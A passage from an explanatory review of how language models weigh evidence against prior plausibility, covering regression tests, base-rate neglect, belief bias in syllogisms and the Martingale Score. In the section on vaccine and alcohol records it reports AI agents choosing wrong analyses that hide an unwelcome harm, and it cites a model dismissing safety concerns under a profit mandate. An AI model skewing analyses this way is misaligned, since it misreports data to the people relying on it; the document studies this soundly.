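A ranking of two cases only catches large errors. To measure smaller ones, a researcher can fit a regression to the answers:

answer = a + b × weight of evidence + c × prior log-odds

For the probability question, "answer" is the log-odds of the posterior the model gives, so Bayes' rule requires a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1. For the support question, if the model gives a likelihood ratio, "answer" is its logarithm. Correct answers then give b = 1 and c = 0, because the strength of the test result doesn't depend on the clinic. The crossed design keeps the weight of evidence and the prior log-odds uncorrelated, so the regression can separate their effects.

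| Question | Judge | b (evidence) | c (prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Sound | 1 | 0 |
| Support | Plausibility effect | 1 | Between 0 and 1 |
| Support | Gives the posterior instead | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | Sound | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | Base-rate neglect | 1 | Between 0 and 1 |
| Probability | Gives the strength of the evidence instead | 1 | 0 |

A model with a plausibility effect of c = 0.3 would estimate the accurate test's likelihood ratio at about 23 in the 60% clinic and about 8 in the 5% clinic, although the test is the same. It would estimate the cheap test's likelihood ratio in the 5% clinic at about 0.8, which would make a positive result slight evidence against infection.

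A model that completely ignores the prior when asked for a probability would give 95% for the accurate test at the 5% clinic and 67% for the cheap test at the 60% clinic. The right answers are 51% and 75%. With c = 0.5 it would give 82% and 71%, which is still the wrong order. The order is correct only when c is above about 0.69, so a model with c = 0.8 would pass the ranking test while still partly neglecting base rates. On the support question, the ranking is wrong only when c is above the same threshold.

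The ratio of c to b is often more informative than either slope alone. A model that hedges every probability toward 50% might have b = 0.5 and c = 0.5. It underreacts equally to the prior and the evidence, which is a different fault from base-rate neglect. The ratio is also the measure to use when a model rates support from 0 to 100, because the units of that scale are arbitrary.

With invented clinics, the researcher sets the prior. With real claims, such as whether a magnetic bracelet improves sleep, the only available prior is the one the model states, and random variation in that number can look like base-rate neglect. Suppose the stated priors center on 5% and 60% but vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the base-10 log-odds scale, roughly a factor of three in the odds. If the posteriors come from separate conversations that don't share this noise, a model that updates correctly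 would appear to have a c of about 0.68 instead of 1. Averaging ten answers for each prior would raise the estimate to about 0.95.

### When support may depend on the prior

A slope above zero on the support question isn't always a mistake. The model might be using Z, which measures the share of the remaining distance to certainty that the evidence covers. By Z, the accurate test gives nearly twice as much support at the 60% clinic as at the 5% clinic (0.92 against 0.49). By the difference measure, it gives somewhat less support there (0.37 against 0.46).

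This dispute does not affect the diagnostic pair. By all four measures, the accurate test at the 5% clinic gives more support than the cheap test at the 60% clinic, so a model that ranks them the other way is wrong whichever measure it uses. The measures also agree on whether evidence supports a claim, counts against it, or does neither. A researcher can therefore add a test that is positive equally often in infected and uninfected people, and a finding that counts against a probable claim, like the null result on the blood-pressure drug. If the question is clearly about this evidence alone and a model still says it supports the claim, the model is probably judging the posterior.

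One can find out which measure a set of ratings follows by correlating the ratings with each candidate measure. Crupi and colleagues did this with the ratings of 26 people, who watched ten draws of a ball from one of two urns and rated how much each draw supported each urn. On average, the ratings correlated at about 0.77 with Z, 0.75 with a rescaled likelihood ratio and 0.50 with the posterior. The same analysis of a model's ratings could distinguish ratings that follow Z from ratings that just match the posterior.

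The prior can also be relevant for a reason that has nothing to do with the choice of measure. The likelihood ratio includes the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, and a claim can be false in many ways. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the alternatives, then

P(E | not-H) = P(E | A₁) × P(A₁ | not-H) + P(E | A₂) × P(A₂ | not-H) + …

Suppose a car won't start and its headlights are dead. The probability of dead headlights is 90% if the battery is flat, 90% if the main fuse has blown and 2% if the tank is empty. In a place where empty tanks cause nine in ten of the breakdowns not due to a flat battery, and blown fuses cause the rest, the headlights support "flat battery" with a likelihood ratio of about 8. In a place where blown fuses cause half of them, the ratio is only about 2. If blown fuses are also common enough in the second place to make a flat battery less probable before the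 headlights are considered, the prior and the likelihood ratio are both lower there, and even a judge who makes no errors will show a positive c.

Real research has the same complication. If companies that sell magnetic bracelets run most of the trials of them, favorable results are likely even if the bracelets do nothing. If a model rates a bracelet trial as less convincing than an identical exercise trial, this may be why. Researchers can control for this by keeping the alternative explanations fixed while they change the prior, as with two urns, or by naming a single rival explanation. They can also ask the model how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and, separately, if it is false, then check which answer changes with the prior.

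### Wording the question

"Is this claim well supported?" is a poor question for this test because people usually call a claim well supported when the evidence as a whole makes it probable. A model could therefore reasonably answer yes for the claim about exercise and sleep, even after reading a weak trial.

Forensic science offers a better way to word the question. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes how the expert reports a likelihood ratio and the judge or jury supplies the prior. Experts can also put the ratio into words, calling a ratio of 50 "moderate" support and a ratio of 500 "moderately strong" support. A model could similarly be asked, "How many times more likely would this result be if the claim were true than if it were false?"

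Few users ask for a likelihood ratio, and a model might answer that question well but answer "How strong is this evidence?" badly, so it is worth asking both. If the model's likelihood ratios don't change with the prior but its answers to the looser question rise and fall with it, the model can tell the two quantities apart but misinterprets loose questions, which could still mislead users.

Asking each question in a separate conversation prevents the answer to one from influencing the answer to another. Some forecasting systems already guard against this. The system in *LEAP* (2026) obtains a prior from the model without showing it any evidence, then obtains a likelihood for each piece of evidence separately, and calculates the posterior outside the model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that removes the current probability from its summary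 of the evidence before asking how likely a new observation is.

Asking questions in separate conversations has a drawback, because a model's answers are often inconsistent with each other. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that seem fair by the model's own probabilities but are certain to lose money. For example, someone who gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 60% and 50% should be willing to pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that can return at most $1. They asked three models about related future events in 30 scenarios. When each question was in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and probability rule allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

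A prior and a posterior from separate conversations may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Asking everything in one conversation would hide this problem, because the model could adjust its later answers to match its earlier ones. Users who ask only one question would not get that benefit. The main test should use separate conversations with many repetitions, followed by a single-conversation version for comparison, with the questions in random order.

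### Evidence the model already knew

Astronomers knew in the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the extra shift, and physicists took this as strong evidence for the theory. But the shift was already known, so its probability was close to 1 whether or not the theory was true. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the evidence seems to give the theory almost no support. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour posed in 1980. A common reply is to ask how probable the evidence would have been for someone who did not yet know it.

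Old evidence is a practical problem in testing language models. Suppose a researcher asks a model how probable it is that exercise improves sleep, then shows it a well-known trial and asks again. If the model learned about the trial in training, its first answer already takes the trial into account, and the second should hardly change. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the model underreacts to evidence. If asked how strong the trial's evidence is, the model may still rate it highly, and that rating would be correct for a reader who had never heard of the trial.

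Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, found that telling models to ignore what they know only partly works. They told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023 on about 470 questions from forecasting tournaments. If the instruction had worked, the models should have forecast events from before the end of their training no better than later ones. It removed only 48% of the difference in accuracy. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the facts they were told to ignore, but their forecasts still benefited from them. Models trained for reasoning showed larger gaps than the others.

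The later questions could have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, had an average squared error of 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ended later, had an error of 0.136, although the two models did about equally well on questions whose answers could not have been in either one's training data. Forecasting past events differs from judging scientific evidence, but there is little reason to expect the instruction to work better for studies than for elections.

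It is safer to use evidence that appeared after the model's training, with web search turned off, or to invent the evidence. Textbook problems such as the rare-disease calculation and the Linda problem appear in many books and websites, so a model can answer them correctly from memory. To avoid this, Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, which invents protein classes, experiments and the probabilities that connect them, so every problem is new. In its simpler version, models without a reasoning mode gave posteriors far from the correct ones, while those that could reason at length came close.

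Passing such a test shows that a model can apply Bayes' rule when given all the numbers, but not how it would treat the bracelet trial, which comes with no prior or likelihood ratio. Problems with invented numbers have exact answers, but solving them takes only arithmetic. Real claims require judgment, and there is no known correct answer to grade the model against. A good test needs both kinds of problem, along with pairs of studies that differ only in how plausible their conclusions are.

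### No room to move

A model that assigns a claim a probability of 100% can't raise its answer when supporting evidence arrives. Log-odds are also infinite at 0% and 100%, so the regression can't use those answers unless the researcher replaces them with values such as 1% and 99%, and the slopes then depend on that arbitrary choice. Rounding distorts the results even at less extreme probabilities. The correct posterior for the accurate test at the 60% clinic is about 97%. If a model rounds this to 95%, it appears to have used a likelihood ratio of 13 instead of 20, while an answer of 99% makes the ratio appear to be 66.

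Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how often this happens. The study used captions of everyday photographs, each paired with a statement that might be true of the scene. Human writers had added two sentences to each pair, one intended to make the statement more likely and the other less likely. In separate calls, the models gave the probability of the statement before and after one of these sentences was included. Jhang planned 23,400 calls across 15 configurations, ranging from small open models to commercial ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some configurations used the same model with different settings or through a different service.

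In all 15, the probabilities moved in the intended direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. But many answers were at the extremes, so Jhang also asked each model for five probability estimates with a weight for each, and took their weighted average.

| Model | Movement, one estimate (points) | Movement, five estimates (points) | Answers at most 5% or at least 95%, one estimate | The same, five estimates |
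|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 10.7 | 30% | 4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 6.3 | 42% | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 22.8 | 25% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 22.5 | 24% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 24.6 | 32% | 23% |

Asking for five estimates instead of one reduced extreme answers in every configuration, but it also made the small models' answers respond much less to the evidence. With a single estimate, OLMo-2-7B's probability stayed the same after 29% of the sentences. With five, it almost always changed, but the share of changes in the wrong direction rose from about 16% to 40%. The commercial models' answers responded only a little less to the evidence. A researcher who compared a small model's slopes under the two methods could easily mistake an effect of the question format for a difference in reasoning.

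Small differences in wording also affected the answers. Jhang introduced the new sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The second wording reduced the movement in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2 to 9 points. Some reduction is reasonable because people can be wrong, but this wording also produced more movement in the wrong direction in all seven configurations for which Jhang reports that comparison. Not all of these movements are model errors, because human readers agreed with the intended direction of the sentences only about 84% of the time.

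When Jhang asked a model the same question twice, its answers differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Testing a small model therefore requires asking each question many times to get stated priors that are reliable enough for the regression.

*Hearsay or Fact?* provides good evidence about how to question models, but it can't show whether they confuse support with probability. Its main measure is half the difference between the posteriors after the strengthening and weakening sentences, so the prior cancels out. The measure is also in percentage points, and a rise of 20 points can require very different evidence. Going from 50% to 70% takes a likelihood ratio of 2.3, while going from 75% to 95% takes 6.3. Nobody knows how far each sentence should have moved the probability, and Jhang does not claim that the models moved too much or too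 little.

### The closest existing studies

No published study appears to have asked models to rate both support and probability for the same items and then tested whether the support ratings vary with the prior probability, though several come close.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for a prior, a posterior, and the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. They were studying sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily with users, and used the other answers to calculate what the posterior should have been. A model with a plausibility effect could pass this check. Suppose a claim has a prior of 60% and the evidence has a true likelihood ratio of 2, but the model puts the ratio at 4 because the claim sounds right. If it then gives a posterior of 86%, its answers are consistent with each other even though it has overrated the evidence.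 Researchers could look for this effect by regressing the stated likelihood ratios on the stated priors in answers like these, as long as the evidence was comparable for plausible and implausible claims.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, also compared models' updates with Bayes' rule. Depending on how the evidence was presented, the updates were either nearly Bayesian or seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rule-of-thumb updates often led to better results on later tasks than exact Bayesian calculation did, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' underlying probabilities were wrong. So when a model's posterior conflicts with its own prior and likelihoods, the posterior may be the most accurate of them.

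Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, came closest to running this regression. They read probabilities from the tokens of open models with up to 14 billion parameters, none of which had been trained to follow instructions. One item compared Shakespeare with Jane Austen as a speaker's favorite author, given that the speaker prefers "social observers". Across 6,460 comparisons, they plotted the change in log-odds against the log likelihood ratio implied by the model's own probabilities. The slope should be 1, but it was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the ten models they list, so these models updated less than their own probabilities implied they should. The change in log-odds is the posterior minus the full prior, and the analysis has no separate term for the prior, so it doesn't measure how much weight the models gave it.

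Other researchers infer support from changes in probability. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gives models findings from earlier studies one at a time, asks how probable a biological hypothesis is after each one, and takes the change in log-odds as the weight of evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) compares stronger and weaker evidence by the model's confidence in its answer. Neither method can detect a model that updates sensibly but describes the evidence badly, because the model never rates the evidence.

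The evidence on whether models confuse the two is therefore indirect. It comes from experiments that test for one error at a time, either by varying how plausible a conclusion is and asking the model how well the evidence supports it, or by varying the base rate and asking how probable the claim is.

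## Does a claim's plausibility change how strong models find the evidence for it?

Logic problems are the clearest test of whether plausibility affects how strong models find the evidence, because the right answers are undisputed. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All mammals walk, and whales are mammals, so whales walk" is valid, although whales don't walk. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because the same reasoning would show that mice, which also need water, are flowers.

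Validity is an extreme case of evidential support. The premises of a valid argument can't all be true if the conclusion is false. The probability that they are all true given a false conclusion is therefore zero, and the likelihood ratio is infinite, whatever the conclusion's prior probability.

Jonathan Evans and colleagues showed in 1983 that people often accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Language models have the same tendency. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) reported that models tend to label a statement as implied by a premise when they already treat the statement as true. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) describes how a model's answer can depend on whether the statement is true, regardless of the premise.

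### Validity and truth inside a model

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the source of this error in the models' internal activity. They used 1,280 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) built from nested categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half the conclusions were true in the real world and half were false. They asked ten open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, whether each argument was valid.

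When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer at once, its accuracy depended heavily on the conclusion:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98% |

A true conclusion raised accuracy by 39 points on valid arguments and lowered it by 31 points on invalid ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues call the average of these two gaps the content effect, which here is 35 points. Across the ten models, it ranged from 6 to 42 points. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the content effect was at most 15 points, and for Qwen2.5-32B it fell to 10.

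To find where a model represents validity, the researchers recorded its activations, the numbers each layer computes, just before it answered. They averaged the activations that preceded the answer "valid" and subtracted the average for "invalid", which gave a direction in the space of possible activations. To compute a direction for plausibility in the same way, they showed the model conclusions on their own and asked whether each was true. In both cases they sorted the activations by the model's own answers, whether or not those were correct.

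Adding or subtracting a direction while the model ran made almost no difference to its answers in early layers, but reversed nearly all of them in some late layers.

The validity and plausibility directions were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models that Bertolazzi and colleagues examined most closely. For comparison, they also computed directions for whether a request is harmless and whether one word is a broader category than another, and the similarity of these to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13.

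The researchers also added the plausibility direction while the models judged validity. In nine of the ten models, this reversed more than three-quarters of the answers in at least one layer. The validity direction had a similar effect on judgments of truth. To push the models away from judging truth during the validity task, the researchers then added the average difference between activations in the two tasks. The content effect fell from 35 to 7 points in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21 to 4 in Qwen3-14B. They picked the layer where this worked best, so these figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat.

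These experiments show that a signal for "this is true" can change a model's judgment of whether an argument is valid. They are weaker evidence that the shared direction explains the error models ordinarily make. Late layers prepare a model's next word, and "valid" and "true" are close in meaning, so some of the similarity may come from the answer words. The similarity was also about as high when the models reasoned first, even though most of the content effect had disappeared. Across models and prompts, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with a content effect about 6 points larger, while requiring an immediate answer added 19 points.

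Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models learn the association from text in which valid arguments usually have true premises, and therefore true conclusions. If so, validity and truth usually occur together in training text, just as support and probability do in everyday life.

Writing out the reasoning doesn't always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that step-by-step answers often have the same bias, with the written steps justifying whichever verdict fits the model's knowledge of the world.

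### Fourteen models and 160 syllogisms

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh tested a wider range of models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2026). They wrote 40 arguments and made three variants of each: one with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", one with the premises in the opposite order, and one with both changes. Every argument had separate labels for validity and believability.

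Accuracy averaged 10.8 points higher when the labels agreed (valid and believable, or invalid and unbelievable) than when they conflicted. The gap was positive for 12 of the 14 models. It was 47 points for Llama 3.2 3B but less than 2 points for the four most accurate models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6).

Much of that average is due to the makeup of the test. It labels nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so 122 of the 160 conclusions have that label. The published totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments with matching labels are invalid, but only 20 of the 78 with conflicting labels are. A model that rejected every argument would therefore be right on 78% of the first group and 26% of the second. It would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points despite ignoring believability. Llama 3.2 3B came close to rejecting every argument, since it accepted only 16%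 of the valid ones.

One can use each model's published error rates to estimate the gap it would show if believability had no influence, then subtract that from the gap it did show. This rough correction reduces the average gap from 10.8 points to about 4. The content effect in the study by Bertolazzi and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because a model that rejected everything would score zero on it.

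Poddar and colleagues also report that the models were right about validity 82% of the time but about believability only 56% of the time. The 56% doesn't show that models are bad at judging what is plausible, because the models were never asked to judge it. Poddar and colleagues scored each answer to "Does the conclusion follow?" against both the validity label and the believability label. A perfect judge of validity would score only 51% on believability this way, because the two labels agree on 82 of the 160 arguments.

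*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a newer shared test that balances 960 syllogisms across the four combinations of validity and believability. The test lowers a system's score if its accuracy depends on the syllogisms' content.

The best models now make few of these errors on short syllogisms. But a syllogism has a definite answer that a model can work out by rule, whereas assessing most evidence takes more judgment.

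### The same records about vaccines and alcohol

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI agents data with several reasonable ways to analyze it. An agent is a model that can carry out a task over many steps, here by writing and running code. In the medical task, each agent received 20,000 invented patient records and had to decide whether an exposure causes pharyngeal (throat) cancer. The numbers were the same in every condition, but the exposure was labeled as COVID-19 vaccination, regular alcohol use or an unnamed "Exposure X".

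Yang measured the agents' priors beforehand by having them choose the more likely of two claims in 162 comparisons. All four agents judged alcohol the most likely cause and vaccination the least likely.

In the main version of the data, the exposure causes cancer. If an agent adjusts for differences between patients that existed before the exposure, it finds an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9, meaning that the exposure multiplies the odds of cancer by that much. If it also adjusts for doctor visits and medications recorded after the exposure, the estimated harm is smaller. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure was harmful more often when it was called alcohol than when it was called vaccination, by 84, 70 and 88 percentage points respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions did not depend on the name.

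Those gaps are not errors in themselves, because Yang asked whether the exposure affects the disease, which is a question about the posterior. A careful analyst with a high prior for alcohol and a low one for vaccination could answer yes for alcohol and no for vaccination from identical numbers.

The agents also had to report an odds ratio from their preferred analysis. An agent that doubted the association was causal could have reported 1.85 for the vaccine, answered no, and explained its doubt, but several agents changed the analysis instead.

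To see why, Yang built another version in which the exposure is harmless but adjusting for later visits and medications makes it look harmful. The table shows how often each agent preferred an analysis that included those later measurements, which is the wrong choice in both versions.

| Agent | Harmful exposure: alcohol | Harmful exposure: vaccine | Harmless exposure: alcohol | Harmless exposure: vaccine |
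|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An agent with a medical reason to include later visits for vaccines but not for alcohol should have done so in both versions. Instead, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the wrong analysis more often for vaccines than for alcohol when it hid a harm, and did the reverse when it showed a harm that didn't exist. Claude Opus 4.8 made only the first mistake. Each percentage comes from 50 runs, so Gemini's 8% and 12% are four and six runs, but the differences are large for GLM-5.2, and for Claude when the exposure was harmful.

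The agents also searched longer after unwelcome results. After running the correct analysis of the harmful exposure, Claude Opus 4.8 ran another 4.5 commands on average when the exposure was vaccination and another 1.1 when it was alcohol.

Clearer instructions reduced the effect. Yang first told GLM-5.2 that the goal was to estimate the total effect of the exposure, then added that the visits and medications came after the exposure. GLM-5.2 found harm in 12% of vaccine runs without these clarifications, 28% with the first, and 46% with both. It found harm in 100% of alcohol runs throughout, so a gap of 54 points remained. In tasks about election fraud and the outcome of an invasion, the agents' conclusions also leaned toward their priors, but Yang found weaker signs that they had analyzed the data selectively.

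Yang calls the evidence of selective analysis suggestive. It is the best available evidence that at least some agents show a plausibility effect outside logic, because the prior affected what they said the data showed as well as their final belief. An agent can do this kind of work without the effect, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

### Rating political arguments

A model's instructions can also bias its assessment of evidence toward a conclusion, whether or not it finds that conclusion likely. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a model that found reasons to dismiss safety concerns when it was under a profit mandate. Its ratings of the danger changed with the mandate, although the evidence was the same.

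Political scientists study this kind of motivated reasoning by telling people where their party stands and then asking them to judge arguments. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four such experiments with ten models, most of them small or several years old. In two of the experiments, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strong the arguments for and against a policy were, and gave their opinion of the policy.

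People who like a policy usually rate the arguments for it more highly. Pate and colleagues compared the average opinion in each condition with how much higher, on average, the supporting arguments were rated than the opposing ones. In one experiment, the rank correlation between the two was 0.79 for people and ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 for the models. In the other, it was 0.90 for people and ranged from 0.19 to 0.66 for the models.

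The models' ratings were therefore less closely tied to their opinions than people's were. The correlations should have been high if models rated arguments simply by whether they agreed with them. But erratic ratings can also produce a low correlation, and the correlation can be high because good arguments changed the participants' minds.

The ratings appear erratic. In one experiment, most models' ratings varied considerably even though the arguments were the same in every condition and only cues such as party endorsements changed. The other experiment used strong and weak versions of each argument, written by the original researchers. Only o3-mini and Mistral Small 4 rated the strong versions higher in roughly the expected pattern on oil drilling, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash did so on the DREAM Act, a bill about young immigrants.

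Many models also declined to answer. Only three of the ten gave enough opinions in all four experiments, and for several models the refusals depended on the information in the prompt, which may have distorted the averages. And supporting a policy is different from thinking a claim probable, so these results are only weak evidence about the plausibility effect. They do suggest that one shouldn't trust a small model's rating of an argument without checking it.

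### The Martingale Score

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to detect entrenchment without knowing the correct answers. Entrenchment is the tendency to become more confident in whatever one already believes. A sound reasoner can't expect its next piece of evidence to make it more confident, because if it did, it should already be more confident. Probability theorists call a sequence with this property a martingale.

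To compute the score, one takes many claims and fits a line through the starting beliefs and the changes in belief:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. Under sound updating, the expected change in belief is zero at every starting belief, so the covariance between the change and the starting belief is also zero. M is this covariance divided by the variance of the starting beliefs, so it should be zero too. A positive M means that beliefs in claims initially judged likely tend to rise relative to beliefs in claims initially judged unlikely.

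He and colleagues applied the score to six models on three kinds of question: forecasts, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a research paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. With step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. M averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.10 for disputed opinions and 0.09 for papers.

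These figures are for each step of reasoning, so with a slope of 0.1, a claim that starts at 80% gains 6 points in one step relative to a claim that starts at 20%. Telling the models to be critical of their own views made almost no difference. Debate reduced the slope, and for forecasts none of the debate slopes differed significantly from zero. Combinations with scores further from zero also tended to make worse forecasts.

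It doesn't directly measure how a model rates evidence, though, because He and colleagues gave the models no new evidence during the reasoning and didn't ask for their beliefs. Instead, GPT-4o gave its own probability for the claim after each step of the reasoning, so the slope depends partly on how GPT-4o judges the reasoning. In a small check, two human readers' probabilities correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72.

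A positive slope can also come from starting beliefs that are too cautious. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) shows that, for repeated forecasts of the same event, a form of calibration is equivalent to a martingale property. So a slope of zero is the right standard only if the starting beliefs are calibrated.

Suppose a model gives half of its claims a probability of 70% when 85% of them are true, and gives the other half 30% when 15% are true. It is then given evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, and it correctly uses a likelihood ratio of 4 in either direction. A claim at 70% moves to 90% after favorable evidence and to 37% after unfavorable evidence. If the model were calibrated, these changes would cancel out on average. But because 85% of these claims are true rather than 70%, favorable evidence arrives 71% of the time and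 their average probability rises to about 75%. The average for the claims at 30% falls to about 25% for the same reason. The slope of the change in probability against the starting probability is therefore 0.24, even though the model used the correct likelihood ratio every time.

Random measurement error pushes the slope in the opposite direction, because a starting belief that is measured too high by chance will usually be measured lower the next time. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) shows that this gives even a rational agent a slope of −σ²/(V + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the measurement error and V is the variance of the true beliefs. If the standard deviation is 25 points for true beliefs and 8 points for the error, the slope is about −0.09. He and colleagues may therefore have underestimated entrenchment.

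A slope of zero can also result from two errors that cancel. For example, a model might count 30% of the prior, in log-odds, as part of the evidence (a plausibility effect) and give the prior itself only 70% of its proper weight (base-rate neglect). These add up to one full prior, so the model would reach the correct posterior and pass the test even though its rating of the evidence was wrong.

Finally, a model can become entrenched in a belief because of the evidence it looks for. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to discover a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers by proposing sequences and learning whether they fit. The models often proposed sequences that fitted their current guess rather than ones that might refute it. Giving the models instructions designed to counter this habit in people raised their success rate from 42% to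 56%. The feedback was only yes or no, so the problem lay in which sequences the models chose to test.

A model can also rate the evidence correctly but fail to act on it. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine models general rules about invented things, then new facts, including some exceptions to the rules. In one set of problems, they asked after each fact whether it strengthened or weakened a conclusion and whether the conclusion still held. Several models correctly said that a fact weakened the conclusion but went on accepting it. Nearly all the models also handled facts that agreed with their current answer better than facts that contradicted it. The study didn't ask how strong each fact was, so the results can't show whether the models misjudged that. But they do show that entrenchment and the plausibility effect are separate faults, and that a positive Martingale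 Score doesn't establish the plausibility effect.

### Distrusting the source

Koehler's defense of scientists who distrust unwelcome studies can also be made for models. Yang makes a similar point about someone who trusts American elections and reads a report that one was rigged. The suspicion can be reasonable without making the report weaker evidence, as in the earlier example of sound and worthless studies. A simpler case shows that this holds for any prior.

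Suppose a witness is reliable with probability r. A reliable witness always tells the truth, while an unreliable one says yes or no according to a coin toss. Whether the witness is reliable has nothing to do with whether the claim H is true. Then

P(yes | H) = r + (1 − r)/2

P(yes | not-H) = (1 − r)/2

Dividing the probability of the evidence if H is true by its probability if H is false gives a likelihood ratio of (1 + r)/(1 − r). This formula does not include the prior probability of H, so if r is 80%, the ratio is 9 for any claim.

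Trust in the witness does depend on the prior. If H has prior probability p and the witness says yes, the probability that the witness is reliable is rp/(rp + (1 − r)/2). For a witness we initially trust at 80%, the results are as follows.

| Prior probability of the claim | Trust after the witness says yes | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 9 | 8% |
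| 50% | 80% | 9 | 90% |
| 90% | 88% | 9 | 99% |

To see why, suppose 1,000 such witnesses each testify to a separate claim with a prior of 1%, so ten of the claims are true. Reliable witnesses say yes to 8 of the true claims, and the 200 unreliable witnesses say yes 100 times. Only 8 of the 108 yes answers come from reliable witnesses, so trust in a witness who says yes falls to about 7%. But 9 of the 108 are correct, because one unreliable witness guesses correctly, so a yes still raises the probability of the claim from 1% to about 8%.

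A model can correctly lower its trust in this witness to 7%. But if it then puts that 7% into the formula for the likelihood ratio, it mistakenly uses the prior twice. The ratio comes out at about 1.2 instead of 9, and the claim's probability ends up barely above 1%.

An improbable claim lowers trust in its source only if an unreliable source was more likely than a reliable one to make it. Suppose a newspaper reports that 482,913 won a lottery with a million tickets. The prior probability of that number winning was one in a million, but a careless newspaper that printed a random number would have been just as unlikely to print that one. Trust in the newspaper therefore doesn't change, and readers are right to believe the report.

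The likelihood ratio can legitimately differ between claims if people have different reasons to make false reports about them, as with bracelet trials run by companies that sell bracelets. If an unreliable witness says yes with probability q instead of one half, the ratio becomes (r + (1 − r)q)/((1 − r)q). When r is 80%, the ratio is 5.4 if q is 90% and 41 if q is 10%. A witness who enjoys telling ghost stories therefore provides weaker evidence of ghosts than one who would be embarrassed to mention them. This difference comes from the witnesses' motives and would be just as large if ghosts were common.

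This defense doesn't excuse the errors on syllogisms, because judging validity means taking the premises for granted, so there is no source to distrust. It is stronger for Yang's medical task, where the source is the agent's own analysis. An analysis that finds a vaccine causes throat cancer may well have a flaw, and it is sensible to look for one. This could justify some of the extra commands. It doesn't justify switching to an adjustment that is wrong for reasons the agent could have known in advance, or presenting the new estimate as what the records show. A user who also doubts that vaccines cause cancer would then discount an estimate that the agent had already lowered for the same reason.

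## Do models take strong evidence to make a claim probable?

A model that neglects base rates can judge the evidence correctly and still call an improbable claim probable. According to *CogBias* (2026), Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found in 2024 that GPT-4 neglected base rates and committed the conjunction fallacy about as often as people do.

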